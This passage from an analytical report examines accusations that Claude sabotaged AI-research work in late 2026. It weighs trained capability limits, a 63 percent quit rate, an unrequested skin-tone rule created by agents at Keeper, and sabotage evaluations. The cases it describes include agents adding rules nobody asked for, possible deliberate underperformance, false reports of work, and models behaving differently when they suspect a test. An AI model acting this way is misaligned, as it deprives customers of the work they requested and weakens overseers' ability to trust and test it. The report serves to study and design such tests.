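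Anthropic's denial about its training could be true even if Claude had deliberately ignored Keeper's instructions, because a model can do something harmful that its maker never trained it to do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models acting as autonomous agents, including cases where they sabotaged code, assisted fraud or mislabelled data.

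The denial is also limited by the phrase "when it serves its models." It covers the methods that Anthropic had listed for Fable 5 in June, such as changing the prompt or steering the model's activations, but not what happens before release. Anthropic had also used training to limit a newer model's AI research skills.

### What Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 not to do well

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than three weeks before the accusations. Arbus confirmed that the company had limited some of the model's AI research capabilities. RBC-Ukraine describes these as capabilities that could significantly speed up AI development. Playtech reports that Anthropic made the change through training and that, according to the model's documentation, it doesn't affect ordinary programming.

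Those descriptions don't make clear whether the limit would affect someone in Astropulse's position. Training a small image model is a kind of AI research, but it is unlikely to speed up the development of the most advanced systems. A developer would need a list of the affected skills, with scores from before and after the extra training, to know whether the limit mattered to a particular project.

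Unlike Fable 5.2's visible restrictions, the new limit is in the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 if it concerns biology. A company can notify users when such a switch happens, but a limit in the weights involves no switch that could trigger a notice. Users can learn from the documentation that the limit exists, but they can't tell which answers it has made worse.

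A limit in the model's weights would probably also affect more people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations with access to Mythos 5.2 would therefore face the same limit.

Arbus reasonably distinguished between limiting what a model can do and covertly damaging someone's work. A saboteur deliberately does a job badly despite being able to do it well, which is different from failing for lack of skill. But training can also suppress a skill without removing it. In the experiments on Chinese models, a little fine-tuning recovered facts that the models had withheld. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5.2 to give poor answers to questions it could answer well, users would experience something much closer to sabotage. Researchers could look for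 this by trying several kinds of prompt and further training to see whether the missing skill returned quickly.

There is some outside evidence that the released model was weaker. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the system card as saying that METR, the outside evaluator, had tested an early version that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". The blogger thinks Anthropic may have weakened the model to keep it below a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The threshold concerns whether AI doubles the pace of Anthropic's own research.

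That motive is possible but doubtful. Anthropic announced the day after the release that it had met the threshold anyway, based on what it expected from future models, so it would have gained very little by weakening this one. A wish to keep the skills from other developers, which was the reason Anthropic gave for limiting Fable 5 in June, explains the change at least as well.

### The 63 percent figure

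Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, points to another finding that could look like sabotage. He reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of research tests.

If the figure is right, how to interpret it depends on the tests. A model may quit because it lacks a tool, because the question seems answerable without an experiment, or because training has made it avoid this kind of work. The rate for Mythos 5.1 on the same tests would help to separate these explanations, because if the older model also quit about 63 percent of the time, the new limits would not be the cause.

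The figure is also hard to reconcile with other results for nearly the same model. According to METR's report, as quoted by thezvi, the early version solved "a clear majority" of a set of internal research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The released version may have been much weaker, or the two sets of tests may have measured different things.

Schirano and Astropulse made the main accusation, that Claude appeared to do the work while spoiling it. Even if the 63 percent rate were accurate, it would not support this accusation unless Claude also claimed to have run the missing experiments, because someone who asks for an experiment and gets none will usually notice.

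### Intent, choice or error

The accusations mix three explanations. Anthropic may have intended worse work, Claude may have made a choice that nobody requested, or Claude may have made a mistake. A choice by the model still counts as incidental if nobody at the company intended it, although it can look deliberate to the customer.

| Accusation | Anthropic's intent | Claude's unrequested choice | Ordinary error |
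|---|---|---|---|
| Schirano: AI research | Possible through the trained limit, if he used Fable 5.2 | Possible | Possible |
| Astropulse: image model | Possible in the same way, but an image model is an unlikely target | Possible | Most likely |
| Keeper: skin tone | Very unlikely | Well supported by the logs | Explains the loss of traits such as blue eyes |
| Keeper: IQ model | No evidence of it | Possible | Possible |
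| Al Toukhi: advertisement tracking | Very unlikely | Likely, if his account is right | Possible, as a misreading of the law |
| Wappy: limits and idle chips | Unlikely | Likely for the limits | Likely for the idle chips |

The trained limit can't explain the skin-tone rule at Keeper. The agents created the rule on 20 October, almost three weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and the model named on the change was Opus 5.5, which Arbus said did not have the limit. Keeper is also a matchmaking service and doesn't compete with Anthropic. Anthropic may still bear some responsibility, because it trains Claude to be careful about discrimination, and that training could well be why an agent treated ethnicity as protected. Keeper's logs record the rule's creation but not where the idea came from.

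Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the "e/acc" movement for faster technological progress, asked Anthropic for outside benchmarks or audits showing that Claude does not sabotage machine learning. A test could measure whether Claude departs from instructions more often on AI research than on other work, though no test can prove that it never sabotages machine learning.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, describes related tests designed by the UK AI Security Institute, in which four earlier Claude models were given the role of research agents inside an AI company. One test gave the models opportunities to sabotage safety research without suggesting that they should. Another placed them partway through work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. The second test resembles the situation at Keeper, where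 later agents inherited an earlier agent's rule.

A test of the November claims would need pairs of tasks with similar size and the same number of explicit instructions, such as training an image model and building a database. Claude and Neon would each attempt the tasks many times, always starting from the same empty folder, and people who didn't know which model had done the work would count the broken instructions and false reports. If Claude broke instructions on 10 percent of the database tasks and 20 percent of the training tasks, the testers would need about 200 tasks of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more to show that the gap was larger for Claude than for Neon.

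They would also have to disguise the test. Help Net Security reports that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned a suspected evaluation more often than those from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that follows instructions more carefully when its input looks like a test could pass this one and still cause trouble for customers. Using old projects from companies like Keeper, with their real files and message histories, would make the tasks harder to recognise as a test.
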